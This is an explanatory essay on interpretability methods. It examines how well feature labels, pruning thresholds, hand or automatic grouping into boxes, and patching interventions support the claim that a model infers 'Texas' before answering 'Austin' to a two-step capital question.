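Automatic scores can be misleading. In the same study, when Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on such scores, the procedure classified 58% of the features labelled incoherent in the reference set as "well explained".

One of the arbitrary divisions resembles the addition mistake. A feature in Gemma is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Both labels fit their passages, so a reader would notice the exception to the first label only by comparing the two features. A "Texas" feature could have a similar gap if another feature were active on every mention of Dallas instead.

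### Coffee, coffins and poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested individual labels in more detail, using sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Some labels matched their features well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active when a sentence was more closely related to coffee. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

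A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the letters "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The label was wrong about both what the feature responds to and what it does, but a test that used only passages about coffee would not have revealed either error.

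Another feature is labelled as responding to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee". It is mostly active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and is inactive on the word "coffee" alone. The labeller named a common subject of the passages but missed the preceding phrase the feature depends on. The labels on the "Texas" features could be wrong in the same way. If the training text often mentions Texas after a phrase like "the state of", a labeller might call a feature for that phrase "Texas".

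Ronge and colleagues also checked whether labels can distinguish similar features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, such as "coffee culture" and "its cultural significance". For each feature, they listed ten terms that fitted its label especially well and compared how active all five features were on those terms. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. This matters for attribution graphs because the labels on neighbouring boxes are often about as similar as these coffee labels.

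Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that such problems exist and are easy to find, so the examples don't show how common the problems are. Their features also come from sparse autoencoders, not from the transcoders that attribution graphs use.

### Predicting what a feature causes

All the scores so far measure what a feature responds to. The chain from Dallas to Austin also depends on what the features do, since the "Texas" features have to make "Austin" more likely.

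Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored both sides. For 1,000 randomly chosen features in one layer, they computed four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Clarity is high if a language model that knows only the label can write text that activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness is high if real passages that match the label activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't.
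- Purity is high if strong activity occurs only on passages that match the label.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activity makes the model write more about the subject of the label.

For faithfulness, they tried several strengths and used whichever had the largest effect:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share of the model's continuations that mention the subject when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest share at any strength. If the subject appears in 10% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 28% at the best strength, the score is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2.

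The table gives average scores for sparse autoencoders of two sizes on Gemma-2-2B, with labels from Neuronpedia and from Puri and colleagues' improved procedure.

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
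| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The improved procedure raised the three scores for response but hardly changed faithfulness. The same happened when Puri and colleagues gave the labeller more worked examples. Going from no examples to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. A labeller given only what activates a feature can become very good at describing the feature's response without getting any better at describing its effect.

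In one comparison, labels made from promoted tokens were more faithful than labels from Puri and colleagues' procedure (0.29 against 0.21) but less clear (0.38 against 0.57). Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) had proposed using both activating text and promoted tokens to label features. According to Puri and colleagues, that study found that labels based on activating text often don't reflect a feature's influence on the output, and that combined labels were more accurate and did better in causal tests.

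A correctly labeled feature can still get a low faithfulness score. The score depends on whether a feature can change the subject of a text by itself, and many features may be too weak for that. A feature for a correct intermediate result could also score low if it only matters in certain contexts. If a "Texas" feature helps to select "Austin" only when the question asks for a capital, strengthening it during an unrelated text about cooking might do very little. The score also misses features that suppress something. On the other hand, scores can be too high because they use the best result from several strengths, and Puri and colleagues didn't check that the resulting text still made sense.

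Ronge and colleagues give examples of features whose effects are close to their labels but don't match them exactly. One feature's label mentions pigeons and "airborne topics", and it is active on "Racing Pigeon". Strengthening it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths they tried. Strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a low strength, and to tennis only at twice that strength. Both features are clearly related to their labels, but the Dallas claim depends on a specific effect, and a "Texas" feature that changed the answer from Austin to some other southern capital would not support it.

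Ronge and colleagues also discuss an earlier Anthropic study that used a prompt much like the Dallas one, "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The Anthropic researchers found active features for Kobe Bryant, Los Angeles, California and capitals. Ronge and colleagues object that this shows only that the features were active, not that they interacted. An attribution graph partly addresses the objection because it has arrows between features, but the meaning of each arrow still depends on the labels at its two ends.

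### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A plausible label might reveal more about the text, or about the labeller, than about the model. A natural control is to apply the usual labelling method to the features of an untrained transformer with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) studied such networks and stated their result in the title of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

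A random transformer still turns each token into a vector and passes it through its layers, so the vectors for "coffee" differ from those for "coffin". An autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "coffee", and the label "coffee" would describe it correctly. But the network has learned nothing about coffee and has not learned to use the feature. An accurate label therefore doesn't show that the model computes with the feature.

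The random-network control probably matters less for abstract features. A random network has not learned that Dallas and Houston are in the same state, so that fact would not make it respond to them alike. A feature that responded to dozens of Texan towns, including towns whose names share no words or letters, would be hard to explain without training. But if the "Texas" label rests on a few passages that contain the word "Texas", a random network might have a feature that fits the label equally well.

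### The case for imperfect labels

Ameisen and colleagues say that their feature labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active, but that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure. In their case studies, changing features inside the original model usually had the effects they expected.

For the sum 36 + 59, the feature labels were good enough to predict which part of the answer would change after an intervention, but not reliably what it would change to. Reversing the activity of the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku confidently answer 98 instead of 95. The features for a sum that ends in 5 became weaker while the estimates of size stayed mostly intact, so only the last digit changed. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself, but by the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, and it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against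 taking such numerology seriously.

There is also evidence that labels improve with better dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues scored their features with two automatic measures, and both scores rose as their CLTs grew. The larger CLTs also had more training, so size may not be the only cause.

In the FADE results, by contrast, all four scores fell when the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and measures, so both results could be correct. Ameisen and colleagues did see finer division in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A "say during" feature should be active on all twelve, but they found no feature that was, and individual features became less general as the CLT grew.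 A larger dictionary may thus give each feature a clearer pattern while making short labels like "say during" or "Texas" less accurate.

Results for sparse autoencoders may also understate how well labels describe the features in attribution graphs. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained autoencoders and transcoders on the same MLP layers and scored about 500 features of each. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, transcoders scored 85.4% on fuzzing and 78.7% on detection, compared with 74.6% and 70.2% for autoencoders. The transcoders' labels also stayed more accurate for weaker activity. For larger models, the researchers tested only "skip" transcoders, which add a direct linear route from input to output. On Gemma 2 2B, these scored 84.6% on fuzzing, a smaller advantage over the autoencoders' 80.5%.

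The failure rates from DECODE and FADE therefore don't apply directly to the Dallas diagram, because its researchers used a transcoder and chose the labels by hand, looking closely at a small number of features. But Paulo and colleagues found transcoders better only for describing what features respond to, and did not test the features' effects.

### What the label "Texas" would have to predict

A rough label is enough for some claims, such as the claim that Haiku uses information connected with Texas. It hardly matters there whether the feature responds to the state, its courts or its cities. But the claim that Haiku infers the state and then uses the result requires a label specific enough to rule out other explanations.

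The Dallas prompt can't show which meaning of a feature is correct, because several possible meanings predict the same activity on it. The table gives three of these meanings and the activity each predicts at the last word of some invented prompts.

| Prompt | "The state in question is Texas" | "Something Texan was mentioned" | "A southern city was mentioned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Active | Active | Active |
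| The capital of the state containing Atlanta is | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Ann left Dallas for Ohio. The capital of her new state is | Inactive | Active | Active |

The third prompt is the most useful because a feature that represents the inferred state should change when the question is about Ohio, while one that reflects an association with Dallas should stay active. Real features would probably give less clear results, since a model may keep some information about Texas available even when it doesn't need it. The prediction would then be about the relative strength of the features' activity.

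A feature's effect must also change with the question in the way its label implies. If a feature represents Texas as the inferred state, strengthening it should favour Austin when the prompt asks for the capital and Houston when it asks for the largest city. A feature that favours Austin in both cases is better described as "say Austin", whatever text it responds to. A feature could pass this test and still reflect two overlapping associations, one with Texas and one with large cities, so the test is useful only together with tests of what text the feature responds to.

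These predictions are most convincing if researchers write them down before looking at the feature's neighbours, because the neighbours can influence the label. In Haiku's diagram, researchers would also have to test the "Texas" box as a whole, because none of the features inside it responds to Texas in general.

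## How pruning and grouping turn hundreds of nodes into a few boxes

The "Texas" box is the result of two rounds of simplification. First, a pruning formula removes most of the graph's nodes and arrows. Then people pick some of the remaining nodes and sort them into boxes. Either round can change how strong the chain from Dallas to Austin looks, even if the transcoder is accurate and every feature has a good label.

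### How the formula ranks nodes and arrows

Ameisen and colleagues prune with the matrix $B$, which is also used to compute the replacement and completeness scores. Each entry of $B$ sums the strengths of all paths between two nodes, calculated from the absolute, rescaled arrow weights $\hat{A}$.

A graph may include several candidate outputs, so they weight each output *o* by the probability $p_o$ that the model gives it. The influence of a node *u* is then

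$$\text{influence}(u) = \sum_o p_o\, B_{o,u}$$

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined influence stays within a set share of the total, 80% by default. If five features have 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence, the top two add up to 70% and the top three to 85%, so pruning keeps only the top two.

The procedure then recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each remaining arrow:

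$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \hat{A}_{v,u} \cdot \text{influence}(v)$$

Pruning weights each output node by its probability and keeps the strongest arrows until they account for about 98% of the total score. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500, which still often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The running total counts some influence more than once. For example, the strength of a path through a "Dallas" feature and a "Texas" feature counts toward the influence of both. Keeping 80% of the total is therefore not the same as keeping 80% of what produces the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the influence lost.

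Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses "Austin" by 3 ranks the same as one that promotes it by 3. This is partly an advantage, since suppression can be an important part of a mechanism, and a diagram can still show the sign of the arrows that remain after pruning. For example, the diagram for Michael Jordan's sport has negative arrows from basketball features to "football".

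The ranking is less useful when effects cancel. Suppose a "Dallas" feature adds 2 to "Austin" by one route and subtracts 2 by another. The feature has no net effect on the answer, but the formula counts both routes and may rank the feature near the top. Someone who follows only the positive route will see a chain that makes no difference to the output.

Influence is still a reasonable basis for pruning. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted features one at a time from the original model and measured how much its output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than the weight of its direct arrow to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity.

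### Choosing where to stop

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers its completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The loss per node rises at each step, but the figures contain no natural stopping point.

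On a single path without branches, a node can have at most as much influence as the node after it, because the later node may also take input from elsewhere. A stricter pruning threshold therefore tends to remove the beginning of such a chain before its end, which may leave a "Texas" feature with no clear source.

Lindsey and colleagues added a step for the Haiku graphs, tagging some nodes of interest so that pruning would not remove them. This makes the graphs easier to explore, but a feature's presence in one of them isn't by itself evidence that the feature ranked highly. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token position, which hides the layers where the transcoder did badly.

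People choose which parts of the pruned graph to show in the boxes, without applying a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their box diagrams, but *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports scores for one from a different model. That diagram, a hand-annotated Neuronpedia graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, groups 21 features into five boxes. With everything outside the boxes counted as error, it has a completeness score of 0.70 but a replacement score of 0.30. This means the boxes account for most of the direct input to the important nodes, but 70% of the influence on the output enters from outside them at some point. Haiku's diagram could score higher or lower.

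### Why one concept needs several features

Researchers group features because a transcoder often divides what people think of as one concept among many features. In a graph for the invented acronym NDAG ("The National Digital Analytics Group"), Ameisen and colleagues found three features on the word "Digital", which respond to it in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive arrows to the same later nodes, so treating them as one unit loses very little.

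No feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts, so a "say during" box has to contain different features on different prompts. Two diagrams can therefore have boxes with the same name but few or no features in common. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises, and that grouping by hand probably loses information. Similarly, a "Texas" box in the graphs for both Dallas and Houston would not by itself show that Haiku uses the same intermediate result for both cities.

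Ameisen and colleagues group some features because they are active in similar contexts, others because they promote similar tokens, and others because they have similar arrows. They also include features with several unrelated meanings if one is relevant. For example, their "Michael Jordan" box contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

### What an arrow between two boxes measures

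Once the features are in boxes, the arrows between features have to become arrows between boxes. Applied to the rescaled arrows, the formula of Ameisen and colleagues for the arrow from box *S* to box *T* is

$$W_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} g_t \sum_{s \in S} \hat{A}_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} g_t}$$

They call the weight $g_t$ "frac_external", which suggests that it is the share of a feature's input that comes from outside its own box. For each feature in the target box, the formula adds up the input from the source box. It then averages these sums, giving less weight to features that get most of their input from other members of their box.

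An invented example shows what the averaging can do. "Texas 1" and "Texas 2" are two features in the "Texas" box, with these rescaled inputs:

| Node | From Dallas | From Texas 1 | From Texas 2 | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Texas 2 | 1/4 | 0 | – | 3/4 |
| Output ("Austin") | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |

Feature by feature, the route through Texas 1 carries 1 × 1/6 = 0.17 and the route through Texas 2 carries 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. Together they carry 0.29, slightly less than the 0.33 that goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

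Neither Texas feature receives input from the other, so both have full weight in the average. The arrow from "Dallas" to the "Texas" box is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, and the arrow from the box to "Austin" is 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.667. The route through the box now appears to carry 0.625 × 0.667 = 0.42, which makes the chain look stronger than the shortcut even though the underlying features and arrows haven't changed.

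This happens because Austin relies mostly on Texas 2, while Dallas mostly feeds Texas 1. In general, let $d_i$ be the share of feature *i*'s input that comes from Dallas, and $o_i$ the share of Austin's input that comes from feature *i*. For *n* features with no arrows among themselves,

$$\sum_i d_i\, o_i = \bar{d} \sum_i o_i + n\,\text{Cov}(d, o)$$

The left side is the route's true strength in the graph, and the first term on the right is the strength the boxes show. In the example the covariance is −0.0625, so the boxes overstate the route by 0.125. If Austin instead took 1/2 from Texas 1 and 1/6 from Texas 2, the true strength would be 0.54 and the boxes would still show 0.42. Grouping can therefore make a chain look weaker or stronger than it is.

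Grouping can even create a chain that isn't in the original graph. Suppose that, of the two Texas nodes, Dallas fed only Texas 1 and only Texas 2 fed Austin. No path would then lead from Dallas through Texas to Austin. But if Austin still took 2/3 of its input from the Texas box, the grouped graph would show a route through Texas with strength 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.33, equal to the shortcut.

Ameisen and colleagues generally prefer to group features that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction, which makes this problem less likely. If Texas 1 supplied half of Texas 2's input, the route through Texas would carry 1/6 + (1/4 + 1/2) × 1/2 = 0.54, and the chain really would be stronger than the shortcut. But they describe this as a preference, and readers would have to follow the individual features in the interactive graph to check whether a particular box satisfies it.

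### What the Dallas labels leave out

The boxes in Haiku's diagram contain features that differ enough for the averaging to matter. The label "Texas" doesn't show which features in the box Dallas activates and which promote "Austin". Dallas might mainly activate features about Texan places, while "Austin" gets most of its support from the feature about law and government, since Austin is the state capital. That would resemble the invented example, and the label "Texas" would fit both kinds of feature.

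The label "capital" doesn't show whether the arrow to "say a capital" starts from the features for the exact word or from the more general ones for its meaning. If it starts only from the features for the word, it could reflect a simple association between "capital" and the names of capital cities.

The label "say a capital" describes an effect, but one feature is in the box because it is often active just before a capital's name. For that feature, the label describes a position in the text. Lindsey and colleagues call the brief labels in their interactive graphs "very rough interpretations" that miss considerable detail.

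An open-weight model makes it easier to measure how much this kind of detail matters. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of neurons that had been picked by hand for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An expert described which words in the prompt each group depends on and which outputs it raises or lowers. Language models then tried to predict the true values from these descriptions. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for four of the eight groups.

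| Group | Words it depends on | Effect on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The result for "Texas" is encouraging because people can evidently describe well both what such a group depends on and what it does. For "say a capital", the expert described what the group depends on much better than what it does, even though it is named for what it does. Descriptions by a language model, the best of 20 attempts for each group, did better than the expert's on the effect of "say a capital" (0.73). But all the prompts were about capitals, so even a high correlation doesn't show that a description would hold for other kinds of text.

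### Grouping by probe prompts

Several researchers have tried to replace hand grouping with a fixed procedure. In Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting, a language model first lists the main concepts in a prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital. It then writes four or five short test sentences about these concepts in a form similar to the prompt. A program records where each feature is most active in these sentences, and fixed rules assign the feature a role and a name. Features with the same role and name go into one box.

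The extra sentences can clarify a feature's role when a single prompt leaves it unclear. One feature in Gemma's graph is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could look like a detector of that word. In the test sentences it is also active on "the" and "as", and its activity is strongest just before the word "capital", so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

An earlier write-up of the project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two capital-city graphs, but its table lists both replacement scores near 0.57. Birardi and Paulo report 0.53 and 0.83 for the Dallas graph alone, with 458 of its 1,182 features grouped into eight boxes. These scores are well above the hand-annotated version's 0.30 and 0.70, but the eight boxes use about 22 times as many features.

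Neither score tests the grouping. As the write-up notes, the scores hardly change when the same features are sorted into different boxes, because they depend mainly on which features are included. Shuffling the 458 features among the eight boxes would give almost the same scores.

Changing the city in the prompt is more informative. In the write-up's comparison of structurally similar prompts, such as those for Dallas and Oakland, about 64% of features carried over. The overlap was 80–92% in early layers and 0–50% in late ones, which is roughly what we would expect if early features handle the shared wording and late ones promote a specific answer.

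Birardi and Paulo also tested the boxes by changing features inside Gemma. For each pair of US states, they suppressed features from the boxes for one state and amplified the corresponding features for the other, then checked whether Gemma named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers but outside the boxes, and 4.2% when they used features chosen by influence alone. The success rate was similar for book authors (77.8%) but lower for company founders (41.7%) and painters' first names (18.9%).

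The controls show that the boxes identify features with specific effects, which a ranking by influence doesn't do. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital boxes, at several strengths if necessary, and counted a success if any combination worked. Some combinations amplified features for the answer itself, which could make Gemma say "Sacramento" without any step through California. The 72.8% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the state box works as an intermediate step.

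They compared their boxes with the hand-annotated ones by trying to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic boxes for Dallas and for 38 with the hand-annotated ones. The results support both groupings, but the two differ greatly in size, so a successful intervention doesn't show that a particular set of boxes is the right one.

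People still make many of the choices in this procedure. They set the thresholds in the rules and can list words that the program should not use as names. Applying the English test sentences to a French prompt about opposites produced no valid grouping. Improving the result required French test sentences, a longer list of excluded words and some manual corrections.

### Grouping by measured effects and by descriptions

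Arora and colleagues point out that researchers who grouped nodes by hand had no agreed criteria for a good group. They propose that a group's members should depend on similar words and affect the outputs similarly, that no group should dominate, and that no group should mix members with opposite effects. With standard clustering methods, between 10% and 23% of neuron pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output measured, compared with at most 0.1% with the method Arora and colleagues chose.

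Their method finds groups that a person might not choose. With the number of clusters set by hand to 64, one cluster in Llama's Dallas graph received the label "Dallas Texas". Because it puts the city and the state into one box, the diagram can't show an arrow from Dallas to Texas, which is the step at issue in this example. Turning off this cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Another cluster inhibits the capitals of southern states, and turning it off raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

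In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) take a simpler approach and have a language model sort features using short descriptions of them. They used 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate result and half with a country. The language model formed a box for the state or country on 97 questions. It missed suitable features on two others, and the graph for the remaining question had no suitable features.

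This shows that features connected with the intermediate result nearly always survive heavy pruning, since these graphs kept only about 40 to 80 nodes. It is weaker evidence of a chain, because an association with Dallas would also activate Texan features. The grouping instructions also make such a box more likely. The language model that does the grouping receives the prompt and the three most likely next words, with instructions to judge groups by their place in the prompt's "reasoning chain" and not to drop intermediate steps from the names. A grouper looking for a chain will probably label a few Texan features "Texas" whether or not the model being studied uses them as a step.

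### Whether other people would draw the same boxes

A direct test would have several people group the same graph independently and compare the results, which none of these three studies did. Patel and colleagues came closest, using 15 Gemma graphs that people had already annotated. Given only a description of a group, a language model had to pick the group's one member out of ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time with the human groups, 80.8% with automatic groups of similar size, and 22.1% with random groups. The human and automatic groups are therefore both fairly coherent, but two people could each form coherent groups and still disagree about which features belong together.

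The boxes for the Dallas prompt do have a good deal in common across studies:

| Grouping | Model | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, by hand | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dallas, state, capital, Texas, say a capital, say Austin |
| Neurons grouped by hand | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dallas, state, capital, Texas, location, say a capital, say a location, say Austin |
| Birardi and Paulo, by fixed rules | Gemma-2-2B | Dallas, state, capital, Texas, Austin, say capital, say Texas, say Austin |

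The repeated "Texas" box is some evidence that the grouping isn't one team's invention. But the later researchers already knew the Haiku diagram, and everyone knew that a person would answer the question by first thinking of Texas. The models and their units also differ, so a shared name is only weak evidence that the boxes group similar units.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the results of their interventions, which partly answers the worry that grouping is subjective. They could not move features between boxes until the experiments came out well, so a successful prediction is more convincing. But they had already seen the graph and expected a particular answer, and either could have influenced their choices. Intervening on a whole box also can't show whether the features in it that respond to Dallas are the same ones that promote Austin.

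Grouping features without seeing the prompt would keep expectations from influencing the groups. One could withhold the prompt and the predicted words from the language model in Patel and colleagues' method, then check whether it still puts the same features into a "Texas" box. This would cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, while a person may need an hour or two.

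## Interventions on the original model

An attribution graph may describe only the replacement model, and its labels may misdescribe the features. Researchers check for both problems mainly by experimenting on the original model. If they push Haiku's activations away from the "Texas" features and Haiku stops answering "Austin", those features correspond to something that Haiku uses. If Haiku then names the capital of a different state, that is also evidence for the label "Texas", because suppressing a feature for legal vocabulary, for example, would probably have changed the answer in some other way.

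To intervene on the original model, researchers run Haiku on the prompt and use the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to compute how active each feature is. They choose new values for one group of features in the graph and add the resulting change in the CLT's output to the outputs of Haiku's MLPs. The CLT determines the direction of this change, but Haiku's own later layers produce the answer.

### The Dallas experiments

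Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited the boxes one at a time, by setting their features to a negative multiple of their original activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin", while "Texas" hardly changed. These results fit the diagram, which has one route from "Dallas" and another from "capital".

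Haiku's answers also changed in sensible ways. It named the capitals of other states when "Dallas" was inhibited, and completed the sentence with words that aren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

The researchers then tried to replace the intermediate result. They traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and got a similar graph, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

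Similar swaps worked for other places, but those that aren't US states needed larger injections to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on this prompt.

These results largely answer the first worry. If the "California" features existed only in the CLT, we would not expect Haiku to name California's capital when its activations are pushed in their direction. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because Birardi and Paulo changed Gemma's answers far more often with features for the right state than with random ones. Any further conclusions depend on how the researchers applied the push and whether a different mechanism would have responded in the same way.

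### Constrained patching

The simplest way to change a CLT feature is to add the change at every layer the feature writes to while the model runs, but Ameisen and colleagues avoid this because it can count an effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 2's output causes layer 3's output. A change at layer 2 then already changes layer 3, and adding the feature's own contribution at layer 3 changes it again.

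Their method, constrained patching, fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers in advance. For a feature *s* with activity $a_s$, and a multiplier *M* that the researchers choose, the new output of each MLP in the range is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the output on the unchanged run. *M* = 0 deletes the feature and *M* = −1 reverses it. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer. After it, the model computes its own MLP outputs again. Attention patterns stay as they were on the unchanged run, so the experiment misses any effect that works by redirecting attention, as the graph does.

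With the outputs in the range fixed, changing one feature can't cause further changes there. The invented "Dallas" feature from earlier has an activity of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, which has a total input of 5 and a threshold of 4. Reversing the Dallas feature changes that input by (−1 − 1) × 4 × 0.5 = −4. This leaves 1, so the Texas feature switches off. Researchers can work this out from the graph, without running Haiku, because they compute the Texas feature's activity with the CLT's encoder.

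Direct effects on features before the intervention layer therefore agree with the graph automatically, and Lindsey and colleagues call this part of the validation trivial. Ameisen and colleagues describe a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word. Inhibiting A automatically lowers B, so the real test is whether C and the word's probability change as expected. On the Dallas prompt, the drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may do little more than restate the arrow between them. The resulting drop in "say Austin" and the change in Haiku's answer are better evidence.

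Beyond the intervention layer, the results can contradict the graph because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect in the graph doesn't exist in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the output as the most important evidence, because outputs are simple to interpret and don't depend on these details of the method.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more broadly, pointing out that the features in the California swap belong to the transcoder, while the effect comes from the original model's output. It also argues that a behavioural test has to count two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same outputs. This is a little unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who judge mechanistic faithfulness by how the two models respond to changes, a stricter standard than matching outputs. But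 responses to changes are behaviour too, and different mechanisms can respond alike to the few changes researchers try.

Lange and colleagues found a CLT that turned a two-step computation into a lookup, and their example shows how an intervention could confirm a wrong graph. On an input that makes the expression true, one CLT feature writes both the intermediate results and the answer. Deleting that feature removes the answer, as the wrong graph implies. This happens even if the patch covers only the first layer, because the network's own second layer returns zero without the intermediate results. Halving the feature with a first-layer patch would expose the error. The graph implies that the answer will also halve, but the sum of the intermediate results falls from 2 to 1, and the second-layer neuron returns zero. An experiment that measures how much the answer changes could therefore reject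 the wrong graph, but one that checks only whether the answer goes up or down would confirm it.

### Choosing the strength, the group and the layer

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting features to zero often didn't change the output meaningfully, so they used negative multiples. When they activated features that had been inactive on the prompt, they often used values well above the features' typical activity.

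They suspect that such large changes are necessary because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible if some of the information about Texas is in the error nodes. Suppose this information adds 5 to the score of "Austin", 3 through labelled features and 2 through error nodes, and that Austin leads the next capital by 4. Deleting the features lowers Austin's score by 3, so it still ranks first. Reversing their effect lowers it by 6, so it falls behind.

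A less favourable interpretation is also possible. A feature never has negative activity on ordinary text, so reversing one may put Haiku in a state it would never otherwise enter. A new answer then shows that Haiku is sensitive to this direction, but not that the normal amount of "Texas" makes Haiku choose Austin over other cities.

The researchers usually changed all the features in a box at once, and the strength needed depended partly on the size of the box. In the graph for the NDAG acronym, the "say _A" box has one feature, while the "say D_" box has six. Reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer, but a change five times as strong did have an effect. Changing a whole box also doesn't show which of its features are responsible, which is a particular problem for the mixed "Texas" box.

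Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. This selects the most favourable result, but the full set could be informative. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act on the answer mostly through boxes at layer 13 and beyond. The effect of inhibiting them should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the patched range extends further, because the patch fixes the layers where the later features would have responded. On the Dallas prompt, the same comparison could help show how much of the effect of "Dallas" on "Austin" is direct and how much passes through later features such as "Texas".

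*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) examined how much such choices matter, using an experiment from Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming poems. They had suppressed Haiku's features for the planned rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green". This changed the last word of the next line only when done at the line break before it, which suggests that Haiku had chosen the rhyme in advance. Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention on seven combinations of small open model, CLT and rhyme. In each, intervening again had an effect at only one position, but this was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word (in one case, one position earlier), rather than the line break.

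Random features also had their largest effects at the end of the prompt, so the location mainly shows where the output is easiest to change. The size of the effect was more specific to the rhyme features, which raised the injected word's probability to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. No random feature raised the probability of the word it most promotes above 0.003. But the results were very sensitive to the settings. The best strength varied from 1 to 25 between combinations, and in one combination, swapping one injected feature for another changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times.

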